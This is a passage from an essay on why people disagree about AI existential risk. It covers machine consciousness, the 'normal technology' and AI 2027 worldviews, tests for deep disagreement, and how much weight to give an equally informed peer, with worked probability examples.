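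The dispute about machine consciousness may be deep as well. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* describes one side, the functionalists, as holding that anything that does the right things can be conscious, whatever it is made of. The other side, the biological naturalists, start from life, metabolism and vulnerability. The article also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, gave itself a 15 to 20 per cent probability of being conscious. A functionalist might treat that answer as weak evidence. A biological naturalist will probably see only fluent text. So the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence, in addition to disagreeing about the answer. (Some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett, think that nothing is left to disagree about once we know what a system can do, so it is also controversial whether "conscious"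 is bedrock.)

None of this affects the chance that machines will take control, because the argument for catastrophe doesn't need thick agents. But consciousness and morality do bear on whether the outcome would count as a "catastrophe". Suppose machines replaced humanity and then lived long and happy lives. Two people could agree that this would happen, and that the machines would really feel happy, but disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. They might be unable to explain their disagreement without words like "bad" or "ought".

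This disagreement over values is probably not what divides most people in the debate. *Why They Disagree*, the analysis of arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, classed about 11 per cent of the root clashes on existential risk as clashes over values, 40 per cent as clashes over causes and 26 per cent as clashes over forecasts. It may have undercounted clashes over values, because speakers left more than 40 per cent of their value premises unstated and language models had to infer them. But the count would have to be far too low for values to be the main source of disagreement.

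### The case for two worldviews

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong are fairly hopeful about disputes over forecasts and causes, because new evidence and research can narrow them. That is true only if the two sides agree about what the evidence shows, and one clash in the paper's main example suggests that they may not. LeCun argues that throughout history, people have found countermeasures to each new technology. Yampolskiy argues that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The language models classified this clash as factual. But LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about every countermeasure in history and still disagree about whether past recoveries tell us anything about a mistake that people couldn't recover from.

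Other writers have noticed similar conflicts over standards. According to *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates*, people who are worried tend to offer a chain of reasoning, while people who are not ask for empirical evidence or a proven theorem and regard anything else as speculation. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* finds that many machine-learning researchers assume by default that things will go well, without confidently believing it, and would want overwhelming evidence before changing anything.

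Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest claim of this sort in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They call their own position and that of the AI 2027 group "worldviews". They describe a worldview as including assumptions, a vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values, all of which reinforce one another. Fogelin's account of deep disagreement is very similar: behind the disagreement lies a whole system of beliefs and habits of thought that support each other. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a middle ground is "surprisingly hard" to find, since anyone who mixes the two views risks contradicting themselves. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about nearly everything.

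Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how hard it is for the two sides to talk to each other. People from the AI 2027 group often ask them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The group then asks about 2035 or 2045, and sees their lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other worldview, because in their own the future depends so much on what people and institutions decide. The two sides also disagree about what their main disagreement is. In its reply, the AI 2027 group treats AI that improves itself as a central issue. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the laboratory.

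### The case for ordinary predictions

The two groups seem to communicate better than we would expect if their disagreement were as deep as this suggests. *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity* (Barris, 2018) argues that in a deep disagreement each position is literally unintelligible to the other side. But Narayanan and Kapoor report in the same guide that they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year, with good results. They found that people understand each other much better when they can ask questions on the spot, which suggests that some of the trouble came from exchanging long essays.

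The guide also contains evidence that it is easier to accept part of either worldview without the rest than Narayanan and Kapoor say. They write that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, so someone can consistently accept one set and reject the other. One middle position is therefore to expect AI to spread slowly but doubt that people can control it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) offers another. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments show at most that superintelligence will come more slowly, and be more uneven and less powerful, than those who predict it expect. Speed and power are matters of degree, so this leaves many positions between the extremes.

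The two groups also judge past predictions in the same way, much as the baseball fans use the same record book to settle their disagreement over triples. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, wrote a story about how AI would develop up to 2026. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it was eerily accurate about the technology, but say that it was mostly wrong about the effects on society, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. Each side can find support for its own view in that result, but neither disputes the result or how it was reached.

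Finally, both sides can say what evidence would count against their views. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the "normal technology" framework "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. The two groups wrote in Asterisk that they were working together on measurements that would show early which of the futures they predicted was arriving.

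These measurements may not settle the dispute quickly. Williams cites an assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The AI 2027 group will see this as the start of what they predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the finding and wait to see whether it changes anything outside the laboratory. They had already said that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, since they predict slow effects even if AI improves fast. The two groups therefore disagree about how much a jump in capability shows, but evidence can help resolve this too, because people can check how quickly earlier jumps changed hospitals, offices and armies.

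### How to tell that a disagreement is deep

Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, takes up the question of how people could know that they are in a deep disagreement. They can't infer it just from the fact that new evidence fails to bring them together, as a small calculation shows. Take the forecasts that the median sceptic and the median concerned participant started with in the eight-week study, 0.1 and 25 per cent. Suppose both learn of something that they agree is ten times as likely to happen if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds by ten:

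- The sceptic's odds go from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, which is a probability of about 1 per cent.
- The concerned participant's odds go from 1 to 3 to 10 to 3, which is a probability of about 77 per cent.

The gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 76, although they interpret the evidence in exactly the same way. Their disagreement isn't deep, because more evidence of the same kind would eventually make both nearly certain of a catastrophe. A better sign of a deep disagreement would be if they kept disagreeing about whether each new finding was evidence for or against a catastrophe, and had no agreed way to settle that.

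By this test, the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 group is mainly an ordinary one about predictions, though it will be slow to resolve because their forecasts for the next few years are so similar. The two sides may also disagree more deeply about the burden of proof. Anyone who wants overwhelming evidence before acting could find that it arrives only with the catastrophe. But people can debate this too, by asking how likely a disaster has to be before precautions are worth taking, a question that people with different worldviews already answer about floods and aircraft.

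### What to believe when an equal disagrees

How we diagnose a dispute also affects how confident each side should remain. Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent confident that AGI is here, Omar is 10 per cent confident, and each considers the other equally well informed and careful. Philosophers disagree about how far such a person's opinion should move us. On one simple view, Ruth and Omar should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own, so both should move to 50 per cent.

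But Ruth means AGI-1, which matches an educated adult on a wide range of mental tasks, and Omar means AGI-2, which could take over most jobs. The table shows three ways their opinions might compare once they say which one they mean.

| Result | Claim | Ruth | Omar | With equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved | Astra is AGI-1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Partly verbal | Astra is AGI-1 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
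| Relocated | AGI-2 will exist within two years | 70% | 20% | 45% |

If the dispute is entirely verbal, Omar is as confident as Ruth in the claim she meant. He has given her no reason to doubt it, and if she had moved to 50 per cent, she would have given up a well-supported belief because they used a word differently. If the dispute is partly verbal, she should lower her confidence by 10 points instead of 40. If they turn out to disagree about a forecast instead, she still has to decide how far to defer to Omar, but about the forecast rather than about Astra.

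Ruth may not know whether the dispute is verbal. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that Omar agrees with her about AGI-1 and a 25 per cent chance that he is only 10 per cent confident of it. She would stay at 90 per cent in the first case and move to 50 per cent in the second, so for now her confidence should be 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 per cent. She could improve on that estimate by asking him what he means.

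The same reasoning applies to agreement. If Omar had said that AGI was here but meant only that Astra can hold a conversation, his agreement would give Ruth no extra reason to think that Astra is AGI-1.

When a real disagreement remains, there is more than one way to give two probabilities "equal weight", and the choice matters especially if one of them is very small. The simple average of 0.1 and 25 per cent is about 12.6 per cent. Multiplying the odds together and taking the square root instead gives odds equivalent to about 1.8 per cent. A government might well respond differently to these two figures, and agreeing on the meaning of "catastrophe" does not show which is better.

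In a deep disagreement, people may refuse to give the other side's opinions any weight because they think anyone with such bad standards can't be their equal. The other side can say the same, so this is a poor reason for either to feel more confident. It is especially poor in the debate about AI, where both sides accept the same test results and score old forecasts in much the same way. Williams admits that the sceptics have no decisive argument, and concludes that they must accept that the people they find crazy might be right.
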